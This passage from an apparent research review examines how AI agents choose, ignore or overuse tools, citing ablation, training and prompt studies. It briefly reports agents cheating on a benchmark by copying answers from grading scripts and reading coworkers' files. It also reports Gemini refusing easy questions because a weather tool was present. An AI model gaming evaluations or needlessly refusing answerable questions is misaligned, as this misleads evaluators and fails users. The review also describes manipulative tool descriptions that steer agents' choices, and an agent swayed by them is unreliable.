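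These programs are short and precisely described, and the models already had near-perfect scores. A debugger could help more in a large program whose intended behaviour nobody has written down, so the result doesn't show that agents are right to ignore debuggers in general.

Agents ignored the debugger in 94% or more of optional runs and CodeCompass in 58% of trials, but this doesn't show that they are less inclined to use debuggers than dependency maps. Paipuru instructed the agent to call the tool, while Daxerer and colleagues left the choice open, and the tasks have little in common. The comparison between optional and encouraged runs is more reliable, because the models, programs and tools were the same.

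### Skill files

A skill file contains a written procedure for a kind of task, such as reviewing code for security flaws. The agent at first sees only the file's name and description, and must decide from these whether to load the rest. An agent can therefore succeed at a task without reading the procedure written for it.

Good measurements of how often this happens are scarce. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of cases with skills. This figure combines two different failures, since an agent that misapplies guidance has at least noticed it. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites another study that set aside 64 of 600 skills (about 11%) because their own descriptions didn't trigger a call. But that study was testing whether shorter descriptions would work as well, and it didn't repeat its trials to measure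 how often an agent would load each skill.

Lee and colleagues have planned a more direct test with 20,400 trials but have not yet published results. They will run Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four agent programs, with four programming tasks and a skill written for each. Before the main experiment, Sonnet in Claude Code must load the matching skill in all 60 trials. This would make it fairly certain that the true rate is above 95%, so later failures would be unlikely to result from a poor match between the skill and the task. They will then vary one thing at a time, such as the description, the number of other skills or an instruction to avoid skills.

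Most conditions will have only ten trials for each task and set-up. If an agent loads the skill in all ten, its true loading rate could still be as low as about 74% (the one-sided 95% bound), so the experiment will detect large effects better than small ones. Small effects can matter when a job needs several skills. Lee and colleagues calculate that an agent with a 60% chance of loading each of four skills, independently, would load all four only 13% of the time. At 95% each, it would still miss at least one in about 19% of jobs.

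## Comparisons of the same agent with different sets of tools

The CodeCompass and debugger experiments each added one tool to an agent's existing set. Other experiments change the whole set while keeping the model and the tasks the same. If an agent does as well without a group of tools as with it, ignoring those tools would not have hurt its performance on those tasks.

### What the comparison measures

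Suppose an agent scores $a_i$ on task $i$ with one set of tools and $b_i$ with another. Over $n$ tasks, the estimated effect of switching sets is the average difference:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i).$$

Comparing each task with itself removes most of the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others.

An agent may not use the tools it is given. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes 21 runs in which agents had a set of GitHub tools. The agents used those tools exclusively in only six runs, and telling them to use the available interface made little difference. The experimenters then removed the login credentials that had given agents another way to access the code. Even then, agents never called a GitHub tool in 2 of the 17 recorded runs with those tools. A comparison of tool sets therefore needs a record of which tools the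 agent called, as well as its scores.

Removing a tool can also remove information that the agent gets only from that tool. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, studied a database agent with a translator that turns structured requests into SQL database queries. The agent could see the real names of the tables and columns only in the translator's output. On one set of tasks, removing the translator lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate by 6.6 percentage points, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

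Khoeurn and colleagues then replaced the translator with a lookup that only returned the names. Let $A$ be the success rate with the translator, $S$ the rate with the lookup and $C$ the rate with neither. Then

$$\underbrace{A - C}_{+6.6} = \underbrace{(A - S)}_{-18.3} + \underbrace{(S - C)}_{+24.9}.$$

Seeing the names raised the score by 24.9 points, while having the translator instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3. An overall difference near zero can therefore result from two large effects that offset each other.

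How well an agent uses a tool can also depend on the format in which it calls the tool. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same tools in two formats, ordinary structured calls and code that called the tools. Eleven did at least as well with code, and the GPT-5.6 models improved by 10.6%. So when a set of tools doesn't improve an agent's results, the agent may just be bad at calling them in that format.

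Some tools may help only when combined with others. An experimenter can find these by testing every combination, as *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) did with three kinds of tool, for a total of eight set-ups.

### A shell with and without specialised tools

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, compared five sets of tools for office work. (Bash is a widely used command shell.) The study tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, where agents edit files, update a project tracker and message simulated coworkers. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. There were 60 specialised tools for TheAgentCompany and 20 for APEX-Agents.

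The table gives the average scores, which include partial credit.

| Tools | TheAgentCompany: Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany: GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents: Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools, called directly | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Specialised tools, called from short programs | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and specialised tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
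| Shell and a folder for saving its own tools | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

Agents with only the shell scored higher than agents that called specialised tools directly, by 21.8 to 24.5 points on TheAgentCompany and by 4.8 to 7.4 points on APEX-Agents. Adding the specialised tools to the shell made almost no difference. With both models pooled, the score changed by −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany (95% interval −3.0 to +1.9) and −0.2 points on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +1.9). These intervals are narrow because the scores were compared on the same tasks. With unrelated tasks, the uncertainty on TheAgentCompany would have been about ±5.7 points instead of ±2.5.

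The agents with both kinds of tool used the specialised ones a lot and scored no better for it. On TheAgentCompany, they made a median of 13.5 calls per task, but only about 6 shell calls on the tasks where they used the shell. On APEX-Agents, the figures were 11.5 and 3. Medians don't subtract exactly, but specialised tools probably made up around half of the calls on TheAgentCompany and a larger share on APEX-Agents.

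This is good evidence that ignoring tools can be efficient. An agent that never called the 60 specialised tools would have scored about the same, usually for less money. On TheAgentCompany, Opus cost $0.37 per task with the shell alone and $0.55 with the shell and the specialised tools, and it used less than half as many tokens with the shell alone. GPT-5.5 saved less, at $0.56 against $0.60. On average, calling the specialised tools would have brought no benefit, so leaving them unused fails one of the four conditions for underuse, even though an evaluator who saw no calls to any of the 60 might suspect a serious failure.

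A few tasks may still have needed a specialised tool. On TheAgentCompany, adding the specialised tools raised the score in 26 of 348 pairs of runs, lowered it in 40 and left it unchanged in 282. Many of these changes could be due to chance, but the average is too uncertain to show the effect of a tool that let the agent complete one more task in a hundred.

### The tools mostly duplicated the shell

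The bigger limitation is that most of these specialised tools duplicated what a shell can already do, such as reading a file, listing a folder or sending a chat message through a service's API. When the agents could save their own tools, they wrote scripts for many of the same jobs. Mak and colleagues list the 30 scripts the agents used on the most tasks, and 23 of them have a close counterpart among the specialised tools.

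The result therefore provides little evidence about tools that do something the shell can't, such as a photo filter in a program that the agent can't control with commands. Even when the shell could do the job, the agent may not use it that way. Claude Code could have traced the links between files with ordinary commands, but it found more of the hidden files when it had CodeCompass.

The large gap between the shell and the specialised tools also depends on what the specialised tools could not do. TheAgentCompany does not include a specialised set, so Mak and colleagues built their own, which has no tool for running code. The gap was widest in software engineering. The shell also gave agents ways to cheat. During development, some copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of messaging them. Mak and colleagues blocked both routes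 before the reported runs. A company might still accept a lower score in return for an agent that can perform only approved operations.

Programming agents show a similar pattern. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with three sets of tools: their normal tools, a shell with read-only file tools, and a single tool that runs code. For each agent and type of task, pass rates differed by less than three points, but costs differed more. With only the code tool, Claude Code was 24.6% cheaper than its cheapest alternative on computation tasks. On repairs to existing software it was 14.4% more expensive, though this could be chance. One likely reason is that it had to write a script for every edit, whereas its usual editing tool replaces an exact piece of text.

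Specialised programming tools seem to have mattered more for older models. Yang, Yu and Desell recount that in 2024 SWE-agent's developers reported a gain of 10.7 points over a plain shell on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. A later agent with only a shell solved more than 74% of a checked subset of that benchmark. The comparison is rough because both the models and the tasks changed, but newer models may not need some of the tools that earlier ones did.

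### Websites, where the alternative is clicking

Specialised tools can make a large difference when an agent has no shell. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks on simulated websites, using three existing agent programs. Without extra tools, the agents had to click and type. The table gives success rates on the WebArena benchmark for the strongest and weakest of the five models, and the share of tasks that involved at least one tool.

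| Agent program | Tools per site | Made by | GPT-5, without / with tools | GPT-5-nano, without / with tools | Tasks involving a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Agent | 437 | People | 36.5% / 49.9% | 10.1% / 22.5% | 89% |
| SkillWeaver | 88 | GPT-4o | 39.2% / 37.4% | 11.0% / 13.1% | 79% |
| WALT | 8 | Probably GPT-5-mini | 52.9% / 50.9% | 24.4% / 28.6% | 55% |

In Hybrid-Agent, all five models gained between 12.4 and 19.6 points. An agent that kept clicking there would have underused its tools on many tasks. Tools written by a model reliably helped only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them, so a strong model may be right not to use a weaker model's tools.

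Lou and colleagues attribute the success of the human-made tools to functional coverage, meaning that the tools together cover most of what people want to do on a site and combine well. Agents used two or more tools on 52% of tasks in Hybrid-Agent, compared with 25% in SkillWeaver and 18% in WALT. SkillWeaver's tools often pack a long, specific procedure into one function, such as finding a product and marking it as on sale, and agents never called a large portion of them. Agents probably left these tools unused more because the tools were badly designed than because the agents lacked initiative.

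Coverage is a plausible explanation, but Lou and colleagues didn't vary it separately. Hybrid-Agent's tools are also more reliable, because they communicate directly with the website instead of replaying clicks. Its agents also had a low baseline. GPT-5 did better in WALT without any tools than in Hybrid-Agent with all of them. Hybrid-Agent normally shows the model long text versions of pages and no screenshots. When Lou and colleagues added screenshots, the benefit of the tools fell from 10.9 to 6.0 points on one site and from 18.8 to 16.0 on another, so some of the benefit came from making up for a poor view of the page.

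Tools generally raised token use in all three programs, most of all in Hybrid-Agent because of its huge library. Its agents also took more steps, since they had to search for and inspect tools. Tools reduced the number of steps only in WALT, which has eight tools per site.

### Problems that agents solve only with tools

An agent's average score can stay the same when its tools change, even if it solves different problems. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that an agent could solve only with its tools. They studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure the images. They compared each model with itself when told not to write code, and with another model trained to reason only in text.

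Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two tool-free versions. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. That leaves 6.8% and 4.0% that only the agent with tools solved. Some of these successes may be luck, since an agent can get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. But the overlap also looks larger than it would with only one tool-free model, because two had a chance to match each success.

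Guo and colleagues also looked at problems where the agent called a tool, and compared its answers with those of the same model without tools. Tools corrected 9.3% of DeepEyesV2's answers on these problems and spoiled 9.4%, so its calls did slightly more harm than good. For Thyme, tools corrected 4.5% and spoiled 4.0%. Because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, more calls on similar problems would have achieved very little.

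DeepEyesV2 often answered correctly without the results of its tool calls. When Guo and colleagues kept the calls in the conversation but blanked out the results, its accuracy on a set of chart questions fell only from 88.1% to 87.1%. When they kept the results and removed the calls, it fell to 80.2%. Writing the code may have helped the model reason, or the model may have come to depend on the format during training. Either way, a correct answer that follows a tool call isn't evidence that the tool supplied the answer.

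These models are small and could answer many of the questions from the picture alone, so the overlap would probably be lower on tasks that need outside information. Even a few problems that a model solves only with tools may decide the result of an evaluation that tests whether it can ever complete a dangerous task.

### Harm from tools that the agent doesn't need

An unneeded tool can make a model's answers worse. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. It then repeated each question with a related tool that couldn't answer it, such as one for looking up astronomical data. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

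Needless calls explain only part of the drop in accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B called the tool on 76% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 38.0%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called it on only 7.8%, and its accuracy fell further, from 99.4% to 23.4%. Gemini could identify an anemometer when it had no tools, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it could answer. It would have scored well on a test that checked only whether it avoided the irrelevant tool.

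The effect isn't universal. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool present, and GPT-OSS 20B lost only about one point. Paturi and colleagues ran each question once per condition. They also gave the models only one tool at a time, so an agent with dozens of tools might behave differently. Telling the models that tools were optional and didn't limit what they could answer raised average accuracy from 63.5% to 88.0%.

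Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tried to locate the harm more precisely. They gave three models school maths problems with distracting sentences added, and a calculator. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% by reasoning in text and only 76.6% with the calculator. Zhang and colleagues split the loss by adding one part of the tool system at a time:

$$\underbrace{-14.1}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-4.0}_{\text{tool-call format}} \; \underbrace{-\,37.9}_{\text{calling a dummy tool}} \; \underbrace{+\,27.8}_{\text{real results}}.$$

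The researchers call the loss from the calling procedure a "tool-use tax". The total is reliable, but its breakdown is harder to interpret. A model that relies on a calculator and gets nothing useful back is worse off than one that only has to follow a calling procedure. The 37.9-point loss therefore includes harm from the broken tool, and part of the 27.8-point gain comes from repairing that tool.

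Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1-mini could solve 95.4% of the problems whose answers went from wrong to right with the real calculator by reasoning in text alone, so the calculator added little on school maths. On questions that required finding facts in several passages, for which the models also had search tools, the overall loss was only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

### Why a higher call count is a poor target

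ToolFailBench, which scores missed and needless calls separately, shows that a model can call tools often and still use them poorly, so increasing the number of calls may not help a developer who is worried about unused tools. Soni's published rates imply that Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on about 84% of all 1,000 tasks, more than any of the other 18 models. On the tasks that required a tool, it used the result properly only 47.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, and called a tool but ignored the result 30.4% of the time. Grok-4.3, the best model, called a tool on about 66% of all tasks and used it properly on 86.3% of those that required one.

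ToolFailBench doesn't show whether the needless calls made any answers wrong, because it marks a control task as failed whenever the model calls a tool. A needless call that leads to a correct answer may only waste money. But a developer who rewarded models for making more calls would prefer Llama-3.1-8B to Grok-4.3. Rewarding only correct final answers can also encourage needless calls, according to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026).

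Agents can often make far fewer tool calls with little loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a task needed a tool, based on the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. Using this prediction to steer the start of the model's reply cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7% across six models. The classifier was also better than the models' own written reasoning at identifying which tasks needed a tool, so the models' internal activity contained useful information that they didn't act on.

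Making fewer tool calls is no better as a goal, because the lost calls may be the useful ones. When Paturi and colleagues told models that tools were optional, GPT-OSS 20B, whose performance the unneeded tools had barely hurt, also called necessary tools less often. Its rate of calling them fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 84.6% to 79.8%.

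## Evidence that training makes some tools more likely to be chosen

In the computer-use results, Gemini 3.1 Pro called a tool in most of the tool-beneficial tasks it solved, while Qwen3.5-397B hardly ever did. Both models had the same tasks and tools, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

One explanation, the frequency hypothesis, is that a model is more likely to call a tool the more often it saw, or earned rewards for, similar calls in training. This applies when the task, the tool list and the tool's usefulness stay the same. Usefulness has to be held constant because people write more about useful tools. An agent may crop pictures more often than it applies a stained-glass filter because cropping is useful more often.

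Training could favour a tool by three routes:

- **Pretraining text.** A model first learns to predict an enormous body of text, which mentions some functions far more often than others.
- **Practice.** In later training the model works with particular tools, and gets used to their names, parameters and output.
- **Rewards.** Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score, and the score may favour tool calls, penalise them or ignore them.

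### Choosing among equivalent tools

Comparing tools that do the same job is the easiest way to hold usefulness constant. *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten groups of five web services taken from an online marketplace. The services in each group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a text's language, and each group came with 100 requests that any of its services could handle. The models saw each request five times, with the list of services rotated so that each came first once.

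If a model gives service $i$ a share $P_i$ of its choices among $K$ services, its bias is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|.$$

The bias is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. If one of five services gets 60% of the choices and the others get 10% each, the bias is 0.4. A model that always picks the same service has a bias of 0.8, the maximum for five. Blankenstein and colleagues applied the same formula to positions in the list.

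| Model | Bias towards particular services | Bias towards list positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

All seven models clearly preferred some services over others, though these models are now well behind the frontier. When no service stood out, they relied more on list order, usually favouring services near the top. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a user is no worse off if an agent always picks the same working weather service out of five, although the developers of the other four lose business.

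The models also tended to favour the same services, with GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA the main exceptions. Overlapping training text could explain this, but so could the descriptions, which every model read. To test this, Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled parts of the tool list and used the same kind of distance to measure how much the choices changed. Gemini's choices moved by 0.450 when they scrambled the descriptions and parameter text, by 0.419 when they scrambled only the favourite service's description, and by 0.338 when they swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular services. Scrambling names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. If the models had mainly been picking names they remembered from training, scrambling the names should have had a larger effect.

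Choices became even less balanced when Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the names, descriptions and parameter descriptions all at once. These random strings can't have been in the training data, so uneven choices alone are not evidence for the frequency hypothesis.

They also tried to predict each service's popularity from seven features. The best predictor was the similarity between the service's description and the requests, but all seven features explained only 14% of the variation for GPT-4.1 mini and 39% for ToolLLaMA. With 50 services, seven irrelevant features would explain about 14% on average, so the result for GPT-4.1 mini is no better than chance. Another feature was the service's age. Older services have had more time to appear in training text, but if anything they were slightly less popular. Age is a crude measure of exposure, and this correlation could also be due to chance.

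### What happened when one tool got extra exposure

In the most direct test of the hypothesis, Blankenstein and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text about a single language-identification service. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the documents, each over a thousand words long, in styles such as blog notes, how-to guides and troubleshooting checklists. The documents repeated the service's name and description many times, and about half included its parameters. The researchers then gave the model the same requests as before, with the same prompts and settings.

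| Stage of extra training | Share of choices going to the service |
|---|---|
| Before | 0.6% |
| One third | 12.2% |
| Two thirds | 12.2% |
| Complete | 12.8% |

The model chose the service about 3 times in 500 before training and 64 times in 500 after, which is far too large a change to be sampling noise. Nearly all of the increase happened in the first third of training. This is good evidence that reading about a tool can make a model choose it more often, even when the text contains no rewards for choosing it.

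But an even share would have been 20%, so even this much exposure didn't make the model favour the service. Some of the rise may also have had nothing to do with the content of the documents. Any additional training might loosen a model's existing preferences, and a share that starts at 0.6% has much more room to rise than to fall. Training a second copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated text would have shown how much of the rise this explains. The experiment also covers only one model and one service.

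The result carries over only partly to tools that aren't equivalent. Exposure multiplied the odds of choosing the service by about 24. If it did the same for any tool, which is a generous assumption, a filter that an agent would otherwise use in 5% of designs would appear in 56%. But one that it would otherwise use in 0.01% would appear in only about 0.24%, an increase that could go unnoticed.

In addition, every request in this experiment called for one of the five services, so the model only had to choose which one to use. An agent designing a poster, by contrast, can finish without adjusting opacity. Extra exposure might make a model more likely to choose one filter over another without making it more likely to use a filter at all.

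Training frequency is a plausible reason why the GraphicBench models neglected opacity and filter functions, but the studies in this section don't establish it because none of them tests those functions. Someone could test it by continuing to pretrain one copy of a model on text about photo filters and another on unrelated text, then comparing how often each copy uses a filter on pictures that need one.

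### Names that a model would have guessed

A model that expects a tool to have a familiar name may write that name even when the list contains a different one. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, tried to prevent this by renaming the tools. Their method, PA-Tool, gives the model a tool's description and asks it for a name 32 times. For each candidate name $s_i$, it counts the other candidates that are nearly the same:

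$$\phi(s_i) = \#\{\,j \neq i : d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\,\}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest candidate. The candidate with the highest count becomes the tool's new name. For example, "Figlet", a tool that turns text into ASCII lettering, became "ascii_converter".

Lee and colleagues also had two annotators with software engineering backgrounds rename the tools by hand. The table shows each model's average accuracy on the four parts of MetaTool, a test of tool selection.

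| Model | Original names | Names by people | PA-Tool names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.7% | 67.7% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 59.1% | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.9% | 74.6% | 76.2% |

PA-Tool helped all four models on average, and beat the human-written names for three of them. On MetaTool, Llama3.1-8B invented plausible but non-existent tools 80% less often with PA-Tool. The benefit was smaller in longer tasks. On τ-Bench, where agents deal with simulated customers, the same model made 98 such errors instead of 115, and its success rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

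It is less clear that familiarity was the reason. Three annotators compared the old and new names without knowing which were which. They preferred PA-Tool's names in over half of their judgements and the originals in about a tenth. The new names were clearer, and a clear name could help a model that had never seen it. Lee and colleagues showed that candidate names cluster more tightly after a model trains repeatedly on a tool list. But a tool with one obvious name would also produce a tight cluster, even if that name was rare in the training text.

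The gains were generally smaller for larger models. This may be why names mattered little in Blankenstein and colleagues' scrambling tests, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 and left the descriptions unchanged. Bad names can still hurt a small model, and they may explain calls such as GraphicBench's ExportDocument, but they are a less convincing explanation when a frontier agent ignores a well-described tool.

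### Practice with a terminal

Developers of coding agents offer more direct evidence from practice. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to an older coding model, recommends using the exact file-editing tool that the model was trained with. OpenAI also reports that a tool that wraps a terminal command works best when its name, arguments and output stay close to those of the original command, because the model was trained mainly with a terminal.

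Other tools, such as semantic search, "require more tuning and experimentation". OpenAI suggests explaining in the prompt when and how to use them, and making their results look different from those of familiar tools so that the model doesn't fall back into "old habits". For the earlier GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI (2025) advised developers to limit the tools to a terminal and the file editor.

This fits the frequency hypothesis well, and OpenAI knows how it trained its models. But the guide gives no measurements. A terminal is also extremely useful, so a preference for it isn't just habit.

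The preference was also easy to change. When OpenAI added a dedicated tool for Git, the version-control program, and told the model to use only that tool for Git commands, the model stopped running Git through the terminal. If a coding agent ignores a specialised tool, evaluators should therefore try an instruction like this before concluding that the agent can't use the tool.

### Rewards that increase tool calls

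Rewards can change how often a model calls a tool even if nobody rewards the calls themselves. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* explains this with a simple rule. Let $\Delta P$ be the increase in the chance of a correct answer from calling a tool, $R$ the reward for a correct answer, $\Delta C$ the extra cost of the call, and $\lambda$ the weight that training gives to cost. Calling the tool pays when

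$$\Delta P \cdot R > \lambda\,\Delta C.$$

If training rewards only correct answers, then $\lambda = 0$, and any improvement in accuracy, even 0.01 percentage points, justifies a tool call.

The paper followed Qwen2.5 models as they learned to solve maths problems with Python. When only correct answers were rewarded, the 7B model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per competition problem. Accuracy also rose a great deal, so the increase in calls alone doesn't show that they were needless. The paper therefore also tested a balanced reward. Among 32 attempts at a problem, a correct answer with the fewest calls earned the full reward of 1, while other correct answers lost 0.05 per call.

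The table compares the two rewards on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on two years of the AIME competition.

| Model and reward | Average calls | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 5.1 | 92.3% | 40.0% | 23.3% |
| 7B, balanced | 1.7 | 92.4% | 35.8% | 24.2% |
| 32B, correctness only | 2.6 | 94.1% | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| 32B, balanced | 1.1 | 94.9% | 59.2% | 53.3% |

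The paper reports that the balanced reward cut calls by 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model. The second figure is based on an average of 2.8 calls before the cut, but the call counts for the three tests average 2.6, which would make the reduction 58%. Either way, most of the calls were unnecessary, since accuracy hardly changed overall. The 7B model lost about four points on AIME 2024, but that is little more than one of the test's 30 problems. These results cover only one tool and one subject, so they show that rewards can change how often a model calls a tool, but not whether rewards can change which tool it picks from a long list.

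### Training that makes models use fewer tools

By the same rule, training should make a tool less likely to be chosen when it doesn't help. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) reports this effect in a 7B model that had already learned to zoom in on parts of a picture. The model was trained further on questions about where objects are in three-dimensional space, with rewards only for correct answers. Early in training, it used zoom in about 20% of attempts. After 80 steps, it did so in about 2%, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%.

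A copy of the model that could not zoom during or after training reached 58.1%. Kim and colleagues think that zooming early in training helped the model learn to answer without it. This is possible, but a gap of 1.1 points between two training runs is weak evidence. Rewarding the model for using the tool kept its use high but improved accuracy only slightly. Encouraging more varied attempts gave the best results, and even then the model gradually stopped zooming. Stopping therefore looks more like a reasonable adaptation to these questions than underuse.

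Earlier practice with a tool affects how strongly a model responds to rewards. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained two models in three ways: without a tool for cropping and enlarging pictures, with the tool and rewards only for correct answers, and with the tool and a small added bonus for correct answers that used it. The training method made a large difference to Qwen2.5-VL, which had little experience with such tools, and much less to Qwen3-VL, which had already had plenty of practice with them.

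Training can also narrow the choice among several tools, which is closer to the problem of unused functions:

- In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), the number of different tools per run dropped rapidly during training and stayed low. Adding a reward for variety prevented this and led to better final performance.
- *TimeClaw* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data over time, describes agents that settle on a few familiar tools before they have compared the alternatives. Its remedy is to hide some tools at random during training, with a chance that depends on how much the agent has used each one.
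- *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a model tools to zoom, rotate, flip and draw on pictures. With rewards only for accuracy, the model often skipped them and guessed from the original picture.

Researchers have observed training narrow tool choice, but it is harder to establish that this does harm. A reward for variety also changes how widely a model explores, so the better performance in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* may not come from the extra tools themselves. *TimeClaw* rightly distinguishes settling on tools too early from settling on good tools after a fair comparison. An agent's final call counts look the same in both cases, so an evaluator would need training records to tell them apart.

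### Signs that a model registers a need but doesn't act on it

If training gives models habits, a model might internally represent that it needs a tool and still not call one. A classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on models' internal activity provides some evidence of this. They counted a task as needing a tool if the model failed when it had to answer without one.

The classifier scored a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It also did well within each level of difficulty (83% to 96%), so it wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones. But the hard factual tasks involved invented people and events, which may be easy to recognise. A classifier can also pick up information, such as the length of the numbers in a sum, that the model never uses to judge whether it needs help.

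*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* compared the signal for needing a tool with the signal for calling one. It counted an arithmetic problem as needing a calculator if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts. By that generous standard, Llama-3.2-3B did not call the calculator on 75% of the problems that needed it, and Qwen3-8B did not call it on 24%.

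In the paper, the models' internal activity predicted both whether they needed a tool and whether they would call one. Just before the models began to answer, however, the two signals were almost unrelated. In most cases where a model called a tool it didn't need, or didn't call one it needed, the signal for need was correct and the model acted against it.

The paper then used the need signal to force or block tool calls on new problems. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced mismatches from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. The smaller improvement on factual questions makes sense, because a question's wording often reveals little about whether the model knows the answer. These figures measure whether the model called a tool when it needed one, not whether its answers improved.

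If habits from training drive tool calls, one would expect a gap between need and action, but neither study changed the training to test this. Sun and colleagues did train models on examples of when to call a tool, but this didn't consistently reduce their calls. Both studies also examine only whether a model needs help, not which tool would provide it. A model's internal state could show that a poster needs more work without showing that changing the text opacity would help.

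## Experiments that change prompts, tool descriptions and the number of tools

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its prompt, tool descriptions and tool list. To measure the effect of a change, they need to keep the model and the tasks the same, and record both how often the agent calls a tool and how well it performs the tasks. More calls without better results don't show that underuse has been fixed. In the debugger experiment, when encouraged to use the debugger, GPT-6.1 Sol opened it in every run but found no more faults than before.

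A better score after a prompt change doesn't prove that the agent used its tools differently. The new text may contain advice about the task itself, and that advice alone could raise the score.

### Descriptions and the choice between identical tools

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*), gave models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one copy. The copies had the same parameters, and their names differed only by a number at the end. They used 258 requests, each needing one function, from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of whether models call functions correctly.

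The order of the copies strongly affected which one the models used. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly on 80.2% of requests and the second on 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first on 76.7% and never used the second correctly. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every later test in both orders. The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited copy and the original.

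| Edit to one description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective one and says to use it whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 55.2% / 42.2% | 39.0% / 36.8% |
| Longer description | 49.4% / 37.4% | 38.2% / 38.0% |
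| Usage example added | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| Several of these together | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

The assertive sentence in the first row overcame most of Qwen's preference for the first copy. Qwen's rate of 66.9% is an average over both orders. Even if Qwen used the edited copy on about 77% of requests when that copy came first, which is roughly the highest rate it reached, it must have used the edited copy on about 57% when that copy came second.

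None of these edits made the models more successful. GPT-4.1 made a correct call on 78% to 81% of requests whatever the edit, and Qwen on 75% to 77% with any single edit. This is as expected, since the two copies did the same thing, but it shows how far the use of a tool can rise without any benefit to the user.

The effect also varies between models, and combining edits can weaken it. OpenAI's o4-mini used the copy with the assertive sentence on 87.2% of requests and the original on none. When the description also included the other claims, o4-mini used the edited copy on 45.4% of requests and the original on 37.8%. A developer who adds every kind of praise to a neglected tool's description could therefore increase its use less than one who adds a single assertive sentence.

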